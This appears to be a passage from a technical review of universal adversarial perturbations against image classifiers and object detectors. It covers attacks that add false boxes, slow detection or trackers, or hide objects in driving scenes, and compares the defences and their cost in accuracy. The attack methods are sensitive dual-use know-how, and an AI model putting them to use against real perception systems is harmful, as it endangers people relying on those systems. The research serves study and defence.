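The scores are similar because missed objects and false detections both lower mAP. Suppose a photograph contains two dogs and the detector finds both, but also reports 98 false dogs with higher confidence. The two real dogs then rank last among 100 boxes, so the average precision is about 2%, even though the detector missed neither dog.

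Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems*, raise further objections to mAP. It compares the output with the true objects, so it mixes errors caused by the attack with errors the detector makes on clean images. Once mAP has reached zero, it also doesn't reflect the confidence of false boxes. These boxes may jump to new positions at every update while a perturbation is being computed, yet mAP stays at zero, so a researcher who monitors only mAP can't tell that the optimisation is unstable.

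Wu's team tracked three other quantities:

- Mean confidence variation is the average change in the raw confidence of all candidate boxes.
- The number of boxes is the count that remains after NMS.
- Relative box variation is the share of the current boxes that were also in an earlier output. During the computation, this is the output after the previous update. In the final test, it is the output for the clean image.

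A high relative box variation means that little has changed, contrary to what the name suggests. If an attacked image has 40 boxes and 30 of them also appeared on the clean image, the value is 75%.

### The PCB loss and a decaying step

Wu's team used these measures to develop a perturbation that adds false boxes. It maximises the PCB loss, named after its three ingredients, the class probabilities, the confidence and the box:

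Loss = Σ oᵢpᵢ / Σ (wᵢhᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the class probability, and wᵢ and hᵢ are the box's width and height, all on a scale from 0 to 1. Maximising the loss raises the confidence of the boxes and shrinks them. Halving the width and height of every box multiplies the loss by 16. Smaller boxes are more likely to survive NMS, as in the Daedalus attack. Minimising the loss would remove boxes instead.

The method takes signed gradient steps, which shrink by 2% after every pass over the training images. After 100 passes, the step is 13% of its original size. With a constant step, a pixel may never settle at its best value. If the best value is 3 and the step is 2, a pixel that starts at zero goes to 2, then 4, then back to 2. Smaller steps let it settle closer to 3.

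The team computed a perturbation with a max-norm of 8 from a 30-second drive on one map of CARLA, a driving simulator. They tested it on drives from seven maps with different roads, weather and times of day. For comparison, they computed a perturbation with the TOG loss and a constant step. The table gives the average number of boxes per frame.

| Map | PCB, 1 pass | PCB, 100 passes | TOG, 1 pass | TOG, 100 passes |
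|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | 165.8 | 346.0 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 63.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 24.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 32.3 | 100.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 70.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 12.8 | 66.8 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| 7 | 6.3 | 35.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

PCB produced far more boxes than TOG on every map. On the six new maps it averaged about 60 boxes per frame, a sixth of the number on the training map, which means much of its effect was specific to the training scene. Later passes still raised the count on the new maps, for example from 1.9 to 63.5 on map 2.

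The comparison changes both the loss and the step schedule, so it can't show which made the difference. In image-specific attacks, Wu and colleagues also tested the TOG loss with a decaying step. When the step shrank by 10% per update, TOG did better than a version of their own loss without the box sizes. The schedule may therefore explain much of the gap.

On the six new maps, between 65% and 97% of the boxes that remained under TOG had also appeared on the clean frames, so TOG added few false boxes. Wu's team give no box counts for clean frames, so it is unclear whether TOG hid any objects. With PCB, the share was between 0.3% and 11.2%. Wu's team interpret a low share as a sign of a successful attack, but false boxes can lower the share even if all the original detections remain. For example, one original box among 99 false ones gives a share of 1%.

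### Phantom Sponges

*Phantom Sponges* also adds false boxes, but does so to slow the detector down while preserving the original detections. A YOLO network does the same amount of computation for every image of a given size, but the time for NMS depends on how many boxes pass the confidence threshold. If no boxes overlap, NMS has to compare every pair, which takes 3,160 comparisons for 80 boxes and about 184 million for 19,200. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of boxes, although the paper describes the worst case as factorial.

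The loss has three parts, each with its own weight:

- For every candidate below the threshold of 0.25, the loss includes the gap between 0.25 and the candidate's confidence in a chosen class, such as "car". A candidate that passes the threshold drops out of this part, so the updates concentrate on the remaining ones.
- For candidates that pass, the loss includes the area of the box, to reduce overlap.
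- For each object detected on the clean image, the loss includes 1 minus its best overlap with a final box on the perturbed image. This part preserves the original detections.

The perturbations have a 2-norm bound of 30 or 70. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this allows a typical change of about 7 or 16 brightness levels on an image of 640 by 640 pixels. The table shows results for the small version of YOLOv5, which scores 25,200 candidates on an image of that size. The perturbations were made from 1,500 driving photographs and tested on 500 others.

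| Perturbation | Boxes that reach NMS | NMS time | Original objects still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 2.2 ms | 100% |
| 2-norm 30, preserving original objects | 9,000 | 13 ms | 77% |
| 2-norm 70, not preserving them | 19,200 | 37.1 ms | 18% |

Random noise within the same limits made NMS slightly faster. In a test on driving videos, the larger perturbation increased the total time per frame from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds, which cut the rate from about 40 frames per second to 16. The attacked frames took 2.5 times as long, which is an increase of about 152%, not the 251% reported in the paper.

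When the loss preserves the original objects, the perturbation puts most of its false boxes at the sides of the image and leaves the centre alone. This works for driving photographs because objects tend to appear in similar places. On PASCAL VOC, whose photographs have no common layout, the perturbation sent only 3,000 boxes to NMS with the same settings, and the detector kept 72% of the original objects. A universal perturbation can evidently adapt to the positions of objects only to the extent that the images share them.

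The slowdown did not transfer between versions of YOLO. With the larger perturbation made for YOLOv5, only 10 boxes reached NMS on YOLOv3 and 5 on YOLOv4. Although the perturbation was designed to add boxes, YOLOv3 found only 10% of its original objects and YOLOv4 only 5%. Strong noise in general may explain some of this, since random noise also shortened NMS. With the smaller perturbation, YOLOv3 kept 69% of its objects and YOLOv4 kept 55%.

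One perturbation computed on YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and YOLOv5 together worked on all three, with between 11,800 and 14,500 boxes reaching NMS. A perturbation computed on only YOLOv4 and YOLOv5 did not slow YOLOv3. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know which of several detectors is in use, as long as the perturbation is computed on a set that includes it.

The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes EVADE, a framework later used to re-test *Phantom Sponges* and three related attacks on 15 YOLO models and 7 hardware platforms. None of the attacks transferred between YOLO versions or even between model sizes. The universal perturbations also failed when the dataset changed, even from one set of driving images to another. This conflicts with the original video test, in which a perturbation computed on one driving collection slowed the detector on another. That perturbation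 had the larger budget and was not designed to preserve the original objects, which may explain some of the difference.

### Detectors without NMS

Some newer detectors report each object only once and don't need NMS, so false boxes can't slow them down in this way. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) tested whether universal perturbations could still add false boxes to the output of three of these detectors, YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR (a detection transformer). Their target was the tracker, a program that follows objects from frame to frame. It compares each new detection with each object it already follows, so its work grows with the number of detections.

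For the two YOLO detectors, the perturbation maximises a smooth count of the detections,

Σ σ( 50(cᵢ − 0.25) )

where cᵢ is a candidate's confidence, 0.25 is the threshold and σ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1. A candidate at 0.24 counts as 0.38, one at 0.26 as 0.62 and one at 0.90 as 1. A second term rewards boxes that are far apart, because the tracker may merge nearby boxes into one object.

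This loss worked poorly on RT-DETR, which makes only 300 predictions per image. A likely reason is that the sigmoid's slope is about 12 for a candidate with a confidence of 0.24 but only 0.002 for one at 0.05, so candidates far below the threshold hardly influence the update. Gu's team instead used a loss that pushes every prediction towards a confidence of 0.55 and has the same slope at every confidence below that.

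The table gives the results with a max-norm of 8/255 on 593 frames from KITTI, a collection of real driving videos. The last two columns compare the processing time with that for clean frames.

| Detector | Detections per frame, clean | Detections per frame, attacked | Tracker time | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26 | 6.0 | 9.1 | 1.25 times | 1.11 times |
| YOLOv10 | 5.9 | 14.2 | 1.59 times | 1.24 times |
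| RT-DETR | 22.8 | 65.4 | 2.22 times | 1.22 times |

The running time of the detectors themselves changed by no more than 1%. The perturbations added far fewer boxes than *Phantom Sponges* did, but they nearly tripled the number of detections from a transformer. In a control test on six frames, YOLOv10 produced 7.5 detections per frame on clean images, 7.3 and 7.7 with two kinds of random noise, and 10.5 with the computed perturbation.

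The size of the effect varied between runs. A second perturbation computed for RT-DETR with the same budget raised the count only to 36.8. The 593 frames came from a random split of pooled video frames, so some may closely resemble frames used to compute the perturbations. Gu's team also tested four complete drives kept out of the training set. On these, the average tracker time rose by a factor of 1.57 for RT-DETR, 1.72 for YOLO26 and 2.50 for YOLOv10.

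At 8/255, the slowdown had little practical effect with ByteTrack, a common tracker, because every frame still met the 33-millisecond deadline. Raising the budget to 32/255 increased YOLOv10's output to 238 detections per frame, and 62% of frames missed the deadline. With another tracker, OC-SORT, processing took 13.5 times as long and every frame was late. YOLO26's output levelled off much earlier, with 88 detections per frame at 16/255 and 98 at 32/255.

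### Perturbations made on classifiers

All these perturbations rely on gradients from the detector under attack. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Cross-task Universal Perturbation against Black-box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, used only ImageNet classifiers. They trained generators to push a classifier's predictions for photographs towards the least likely label, then added the resulting perturbations to images for detectors. Detectors often take larger images than classifiers, so the team either stretched the perturbation to fit or tiled it.

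The strongest perturbation came from DenseNet-169. It lowered YOLOv3's mAP on COCO from 40.9% to 10.0% and Faster R-CNN's mAP on PASCAL VOC from 69.5% to 24.1%. These are the best results from dozens of combinations of classifier, generator, training set and method of enlargement. Other combinations with the same type of generator lowered YOLOv3's mAP by as little as 12 percentage points and Faster R-CNN's by as little as 14.

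The perturbations were also large, with a max-norm of 20. The universal version of TOG, computed on YOLOv3 itself, left it with 23% of its clean mAP on COCO at a max-norm of about 8. The best perturbation made with a classifier left it with 24%. The comparison is rough because the clean scores in the two experiments differ, but it suggests that an attacker without access to the detector can achieve a similar effect with 2.5 times the max-norm.

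Repeating the perturbation worked better than stretching it in every test with this type of generator. With the DenseNet-169 perturbation, repeating lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN by 45.4 points, compared with 29.4 for stretching. Stretching makes the edges in a pattern coarser, while repeating keeps them at the scale to which the classifier responded. The repetition itself may also help, since Zhang and colleagues found in their 2021 work on jigsaw images that a plain checkerboard disrupts many classifiers.

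The results for a second type of generator, a recursive U-Net, support the same conclusion. Its perturbations reduced mAP by about 18 or 19 points on YOLOv3 and about 34 or 35 on Faster R-CNN with tiling, regardless of the classifier or the number of training classes. The cross-task team attributes this consistency to the generator's recursive design. If the generator produced nearly the same pattern each time, training had little influence on the pattern, and a fixed texture would produce much of the effect. Testing random noise and simple textures under the same limit on perturbation size could settle the question.

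The generators for the cross-task perturbations were trained on ImageNet photographs, so the perturbations are not data-free. The tests are evidence that perturbations transfer from classifiers to detectors, but they don't show whether a perturbation made without photographs would also transfer. GD-UAP's success on segmentation networks makes such transfer plausible.

### Patches, camouflage and low-rank patterns

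A visible pattern on the object itself moves with the object, so it doesn't need to work all over the image. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, designed camouflage that attacks the region proposals, the class and the box position together. They call it "universal" because one pattern is meant to work on every object of a category, such as every person, in different scenes.

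The optimisation constrains the camouflage to look natural to people rather than to stay within a small p-norm bound. Huang's team tested it in a simulated 3D environment and in the real world, where it outperformed earlier physical attacks. It also works on objects that bend, which most earlier attacks did not target.

A pattern that has to be on the object must work despite changes in distance and viewing angle. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which altered traffic signs fooled an autonomous vehicle only from certain angles and within half a metre of the camera. Such a pattern also can't hide other objects in the scene. According to the cross-task team, DPatch, an earlier patch attack, disrupts Faster R-CNN and YOLO wherever it is in the image, but is easy to see.

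Jacob, Shao and Kasneci (2025), in *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences*, perturb the whole image but replace the p-norm bound with a penalty on the nuclear norm. This is the sum of the singular values of each colour channel of the perturbation, treated as a matrix. Regular patterns have few large singular values, and stripes, or a checkerboard that brightens and darkens alternate squares by the same amount, have only one that isn't zero. The penalty therefore favours simple, repeated structure, most of which ends up in the background of the video.

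The method computes one perturbation for all the frames of a clip. Jacob's team measured its effect on Mask R-CNN, a two-stage detector, using the box ratio. This is the number of boxes on the attacked frames divided by the number on the clean frames. The ratio is 0 when every box has disappeared, but a ratio of 1 is ambiguous, because an attack that hides ten objects and adds ten false ones has the same ratio as no attack.

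On seven surveillance scenes, the average ratio was 0.06, compared with 0.63 for the best earlier method that also favours simple patterns. On 15 clips of a road junction, the ratio was 0.19, compared with 0.34. Keeping only the largest singular value in each colour channel, which allows little more than a grid of stripes, raised the ratio to 0.45 on the surveillance scenes and 0.42 on the junction clips, so even this simple pattern removed more than half of the boxes.

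These are among the strongest results for hiding objects with a universal perturbation, but they cover a narrow range of images. The method assumes a fixed camera, so the background is nearly the same in every frame and the perturbation only has to work for the people and vehicles that pass through.

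## Defences and their cost in accuracy

A universal perturbation is the same for every image, so a defender who obtains it can subtract it. This restores every pixel exactly, except where clipping changed the value. For example, if the perturbation adds 10 to a pixel value of 252, clipping reduces the result from 262 to 255, and subtracting 10 then gives 245 instead of 252.

The attacker can respond by computing another perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli's team computed five for GoogLeNet that were nearly perpendicular to one another. Removing from any one of them its component along another would shorten it by at most about 0.5%.

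A lasting defence has to work against perturbations that the defender has never seen. In principle, this should be easier for universal perturbations than for image-specific ones. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* puts three average losses in order, for the same norm bound:

clean loss ≤ loss under the worst universal perturbation ≤ loss under the worst image-specific perturbations

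The second inequality holds because an image-specific attacker could always choose the universal perturbation for every image.

Results also depend on what the attacker knows. A fixed test uses perturbations computed on the original network, while an adaptive test uses new ones computed on the defended network, which are much harder to withstand.

### Fine-tuning on a pool of perturbations

In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues continued training VGG-F on perturbed photographs. They computed ten universal perturbations, then made five more passes over the training set, giving each image a 50% chance of receiving one of the ten at random. They scaled the perturbation for each image to the smallest size that changed its label, because the network overfitted more when they added the perturbation unscaled.

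In an adaptive test, a new perturbation computed on the fine-tuned network fooled it on 76.2% of validation images, compared with 93.7% before fine-tuning. When the training was repeated with ten more perturbations computed on the fine-tuned network, the fooling rate rose to 80.0%. No further round brought it below 76.2%. The error rate on clean images rose slightly.

The shared adversarial training paper suggests that the network overfits to the fixed pool, learning to resist those ten patterns while the attacker can find others. Sun and colleagues saw limited protection even when the defender knew the attacker's target label. After they fine-tuned networks on ten perturbations for that label, the attack still succeeded on 22.3% of images.

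### Universal adversarial training

A defender can avoid a fixed pool by updating the perturbation throughout training. Shafahi and colleagues set this up as a min-max problem:

minimum over w of the maximum over v of (1/n) Σ L(w, xᵢ + v, yᵢ), subject to ‖v‖∞ ≤ ξ

The attacker chooses the perturbation v to raise the loss, and the defender chooses the network's weights w to lower it. Solving the inner problem from scratch after every change to the weights would take far too long. Shafahi's team instead keep one perturbation for the whole of training and update it once per batch:

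1. Add v to the batch and change the weights to lower the loss.
2. Compute the gradient for the pixels with the new weights, move v one signed step to raise the loss, and clip it.

The step is as large as the bound, so with a bound of 8, an entry of the perturbation v can go from 8 to −8 in two updates. This helps v keep up with the changing network.

The method needs two gradient computations per batch, twice as many as ordinary training. Image-specific adversarial training with seven attack steps needs eight, because a perturbation made for one batch of photographs is of little use on the next, whereas the universal method keeps improving the same perturbation from batch to batch. A version that computes the gradients for the weights and the pixels in the same backward pass needs almost no more computation than ordinary training.

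The table shows the accuracy of a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, where the perturbations had a max-norm bound of 8, and of AlexNet on ImageNet, where the bound was 10. The tests were adaptive, meaning that new universal perturbations were computed on the hardened networks.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under universal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
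| CIFAR-10 | Image-specific, one step | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Image-specific, seven steps | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Universal | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Universal, low-cost | 93.5% | 86.1% |
| AlexNet | Ordinary | 56.4% | 3.9% |
| AlexNet | Universal | 49.5% | 42.0% |
| AlexNet | Universal, low-cost | 48.4% | 28.3% |

On CIFAR-10, universal training lowers clean accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, and the attack then lowers it by only another 1.7. On ImageNet, universal training lowers AlexNet's clean accuracy by 6.9 points, from 56.4% to 49.5%. If an attacker perturbs a share q of the images, AlexNet's accuracy in percent is 56.4 − 52.5q with ordinary training and 49.5 − 7.5q with universal training. Universal training therefore gives higher overall accuracy when the attacker perturbs more than about 15% of the images.

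The method also works on a larger network. Under a universal attack, a hardened ResNet-101 classified 74.4% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 7.2% for an ordinary ResNet-101.

This protection mostly does not extend to image-specific attacks. One such attack, using 20 steps, reduced the accuracy of a network hardened against universal perturbations to 17.2%. For ImageNet, Shafahi's team knew of no network that could resist image-specific attacks with a max-norm of 10, so defending against universal perturbations alone was the more realistic goal.

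### Perturbations shared by part of a batch

*Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* questions whether a single perturbation, updated once per batch, can keep up with the network as it trains. Its method computes new perturbations for every batch, each shared by a group of images. When each group contains only one image, this is image-specific adversarial training. Larger groups bring the training loss closer to the loss under a universal perturbation, and group size barely affects computation time.

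The researchers measured robustness by the smallest max-norm at which they could find a universal perturbation that caused errors on 75% of images. They searched for it on each defended network, so this test was adaptive too. The result is an upper limit on robustness, because a better attack might succeed with a smaller perturbation.

On CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet-20 with a clean accuracy of 93.25% failed at a max-norm of 14.9. Training with groups of 64 raised this to 22.7 without reducing clean accuracy, and to 44.1 with clean accuracy lowered to 90%. At the same clean accuracy, image-specific training gave values about 5 lower. One pass over the training images took 189 seconds with either method, compared with 3,118 seconds for the 2016 fine-tuning method, which also gave less protection.

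On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the threshold rose from 8.4 to 15.0 with no loss of accuracy. It rose to 25.6 when clean accuracy fell from 77.6% to 72.7%. A perturbation of that size is clearly visible, so even when the defence does not stop an attack, it can make the attack easier for a person to notice.

### The perturbation rectifying network

Adversarial training changes the classifier, which may be inconvenient if the classifier is already in use. Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017), in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, leave the classifier unchanged and put a second network, the perturbation rectifying network, in front of it. This network takes an image and produces a repaired one of the same size. Training adjusts only this network's weights, so that the classifier gives the repaired image the label it gave the clean one, even if the two images don't match pixel for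 pixel.

For each classifier and type of norm, the team computed 25 perturbations with the original UAP algorithm, using 20 for training and five for testing. Computing hundreds more would have taken too long, so they made synthetic ones by adding random positive multiples of the existing perturbations until the sum reached the norm bound. This brought the training set to 250. The synthetic perturbations fooled the classifier on fewer images than the real ones did, but including them improved the repairs.

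Repairing clean images sometimes causes errors, which reduced accuracy by 1–2%. The defence therefore includes a detector. It subtracts the repaired image from the input, separates the difference into coarse and fine patterns, and uses these patterns to determine whether the input was perturbed. The classifier receives the repaired image only if the detector finds a perturbation.

In the main test, half of the images were perturbed. With a max-norm of 10, the defended GoogLeNet kept 96.4% of its clean accuracy on this mixture. If the clean half lost nothing, the perturbed half kept about 93%. When the training and test perturbations came from different classifiers, accuracy on the mixture fell to between 73.8% and 93.5% of clean accuracy.

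All of these tests used fixed perturbations. The five test perturbations were new to the defence, but the same algorithm had produced them on undefended classifiers. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew the rectifying network could compute gradients through it and the classifier together, and they recommend keeping the rectifying network secret. They expect stronger perturbations to be easier to detect, but Shafahi's team point out that when this type of defence was used against image-specific perturbations, informed attackers easily defeated it.

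Even a fixed test can expose a defence's weakness if the perturbations come from another method. Mopuri and colleagues tested the rectifying network with GD-UAP, which over-activates a network's features instead of pushing images across decision boundaries. The defence reduced the original algorithm's fooling rate on GoogLeNet from 78.5% to 21.35%, but that of the GD-UAP version that uses real images only from 83.54% to 52.50%. The rectifying network had apparently learned to remove the original algorithm's patterns rather than universal perturbations in general.

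### Filtering the input

A filter needs no examples of perturbations. If a perturbation alternates between 10 and −10 from one pixel to the next, averaging neighbouring pixels cancels it. But averaging also removes fine detail from the photograph. Bilateral smoothing limits this loss by giving more weight to neighbours of similar brightness, so strong edges stay sharp.

The table shows the results of Mopuri's team on GoogLeNet. The last three columns give fooling rates.

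| Defence | Clean accuracy | GD-UAP, range prior | GD-UAP, real images | Original UAP algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.74% | 71.44% | 83.54% | 78.5% |
| Ten crops of each image | 70.94% | 54.3% | 66.6% | – |
| JPEG, quality 75% | 67.50% | 51.22% | 61.38% | 42.62% |
| JPEG, quality 50% | 64.16% | 41.84% | 44.62% | 31.40% |
| Colours reduced to 3 bits | 63.20% | 61.34% | 72.30% | 69.62% |
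| Bilateral smoothing | 60.28% | 21.50% | 22.34% | 22.74% |
| Gaussian smoothing | 58.12% | 35.62% | 32.66% | 32.78% |
| Rectifying network | 68.90% | 46.60% | 52.50% | 21.35% |

Bilateral smoothing is the most effective filter. It reduces the fooling rates of all three attacks to nearly the same level, which suggests that its effectiveness depends much less on the attack algorithm than the rectifying network's does. But it also lowers accuracy on clean images by 9.5 points. Across six networks, it removed between 9.7% and 18.2% of the clean accuracy and left fooling rates of 21.5% to 35.8%. Mopuri's team consider this loss of accuracy unacceptable. Evaluating ten crops of each image does not reduce clean accuracy, but the attacks still fool the network on more than half of the images.

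Reducing the number of colours hardly helps, probably because rounding makes the perturbation coarser without reducing its average size. With 3 bits, each colour channel has eight levels, about 36 apart. If pixel values are evenly spread, adding 10 moves about 27% of them to the next level, which changes them by 36, so the average change is still 10.

These tests also used fixed perturbations, which Mopuri's team did not recompute with the filters in place. Gaussian smoothing is a weighted average, so an attacker could easily take gradients through it and look for a coarser pattern that survives. An attacker who knew about the filters could therefore probably achieve higher fooling rates than those in the table.

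Mopuri's team also tested a network whose first layers are fixed filters that can't amplify differences between inputs. Perturbations computed on VGG-13 fooled it on 28.9% to 33.9% of images, compared with 35.1% to 43.9% for ResNet-18. This was a black-box test, so it doesn't show how well the design would withstand perturbations computed on the network itself.

### Democratic Training against noise and patches

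Sun and colleagues found that a few neurons dominate a network's deep layers when it processes a perturbed image. Their defence, Democratic Training (2025), reproduces this effect by adding to each clean image a small perturbation that lowers the entropy of a deep layer. It then fine-tunes the network to label the image correctly with and without the perturbation. The defender needs at most 5% of the training images, and doesn't need any universal perturbations or knowledge of the attacker's target. Fine-tuning took an average of 19 minutes.

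In fixed tests on seven networks, the success rate of targeted perturbations fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell by about 2 percentage points. On six networks, the success rate of LaVAN, a patch attack that covers 2% of the image, fell from 60.1% to 1.4%, although the defence had been trained only on bounded noise.

The next table compares Democratic Training with other defences against targeted noise. TRADES is a form of image-specific adversarial training. DensePure uses an image generator to remove noise several times and takes a majority vote. Selective feature regeneration adds layers that repair vulnerable features, and norm clipping limits the size of a network's feature vectors. The figures for Democratic Training include one more network than those for the other defences.

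| Defence | Change in clean accuracy, points | Accuracy under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Training | −2 | 69.3% | 2.8% |
| TRADES | −11.0 | 81.6% | 2.2% |
| DensePure | −12.1 | 80.2% | 1.0% |
| Selective feature regeneration | −2.2 | 46.8% | 1.1% |
| Norm clipping | −7.3 | 15.0% | 55.9% |

A network can still give wrong answers when the attack's success rate is low. Selective feature regeneration almost always prevents the attacker's chosen label, but more than half of the answers are still wrong. TRADES and DensePure restore more correct answers than Democratic Training, but they reduce clean accuracy by more than five times as much. Norm clipping was designed for patches, which tend to produce very large feature vectors, and it does little against noise.

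Democratic Training did worse in the adaptive test. When Sun's team computed new targeted noise on six of the fine-tuned networks, it succeeded on an average of 23.6% of images (range 5.8% to 40.9%), and accuracy fell to 48.6%. The team did not report a similar test with new patches.

Another attack, designed to keep the entropy high, succeeded on fewer than 1% of images. But this test seems to have used perturbations computed on the original ResNet-50. Without an entropy term, such perturbations succeeded on 0.1% of images, while those computed on the fine-tuned network succeeded on 11.5%. An attacker evidently gains more from access to the defended network than from knowing how the defence works.

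The defence also worked less well against untargeted perturbations. It cut their average fooling rate from 90.7% to 30.0%, but they still changed VGG-19's label on 55.9% of images. Sun's team suggest the defence is weaker here because untargeted perturbations don't lower the entropy as clearly.

None of these teams tested a flow field. Training on bounded noise may offer little protection against one, because moving an edge can change pixel values by many times the noise bound.

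### Adversarial training for detectors

Detectors have lost much more accuracy in exchange for robustness. Chen and colleagues trained SSD on image-specific perturbations from their class-balanced attack, with a max-norm of 8. To save time, they updated the perturbation and the detector's weights together, four times per batch, a method derived from the version of universal adversarial training that needs less computation.

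The table gives mAP on clean images and under two image-specific attacks with ten steps. The second row is for Chen's implementation of Zhang and Wang's method. The method in the third row caps each object's loss but does not balance the classes.

| Training | VOC, clean | VOC, class attack | VOC, balanced attack | COCO, clean | COCO, class attack | COCO, balanced attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
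| Ordinary | 75.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 45.1% | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Zhang and Wang | 46.6% | 22.1% | 18.2% | 24.2% | 13.0% | 7.7% |
| Object losses capped | 51.8% | 22.9% | 20.3% | 21.1% | 10.0% | 7.4% |
| Class-balanced | 51.3% | 22.4% | 19.9% | 23.7% | 14.2% | 9.2% |

Class-balanced training lowers clean mAP by 24 points on PASCAL VOC and by 21 on COCO, almost half of the original score. The attacks still remove much of the remaining mAP. Balancing the classes helps on COCO but not on PASCAL VOC. By the same rough calculation as for AlexNet, the defence would be worth using on PASCAL VOC only if an attacker perturbed more than about half of the images.

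Choi and Tian use the objectness term of the loss in adversarial training of YOLOv4. For each image, they compute three perturbations with a single gradient step, one for each term of the loss, and keep the one that raises the total loss most. They then train the detector on both the clean image and the perturbed one. This training improved mAP under image-specific attacks on objectness by up to 21 points on KITTI and up to 12 on traffic images from COCO.

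Both teams defended against perturbations computed for each image. Defending only against universal ones might reduce a detector's accuracy less, and the shared adversarial training experiments support this for segmentation. The researchers compared two versions of FCN-8s with about the same clean performance, a mean IoU of roughly 45%, down from 49.3% before hardening. For each version, they measured the smallest max-norm an attack needed to make at least 95% of pixels match a chosen map.

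| Training | Universal attack | Image-specific attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.9 | about 3 |
| Image-specific | 62.5 | 11 |
| Shared by groups of five images | 111.7 | 5.9 |

For the same loss in performance on clean images, training on shared perturbations gave much more protection against universal perturbations and less against image-specific ones. The researchers explain that this training mainly teaches a network to ignore added patterns. A universal perturbation can only add false patterns, because the attacker doesn't know where the edges of objects will be, whereas an image-specific one can also weaken those edges.
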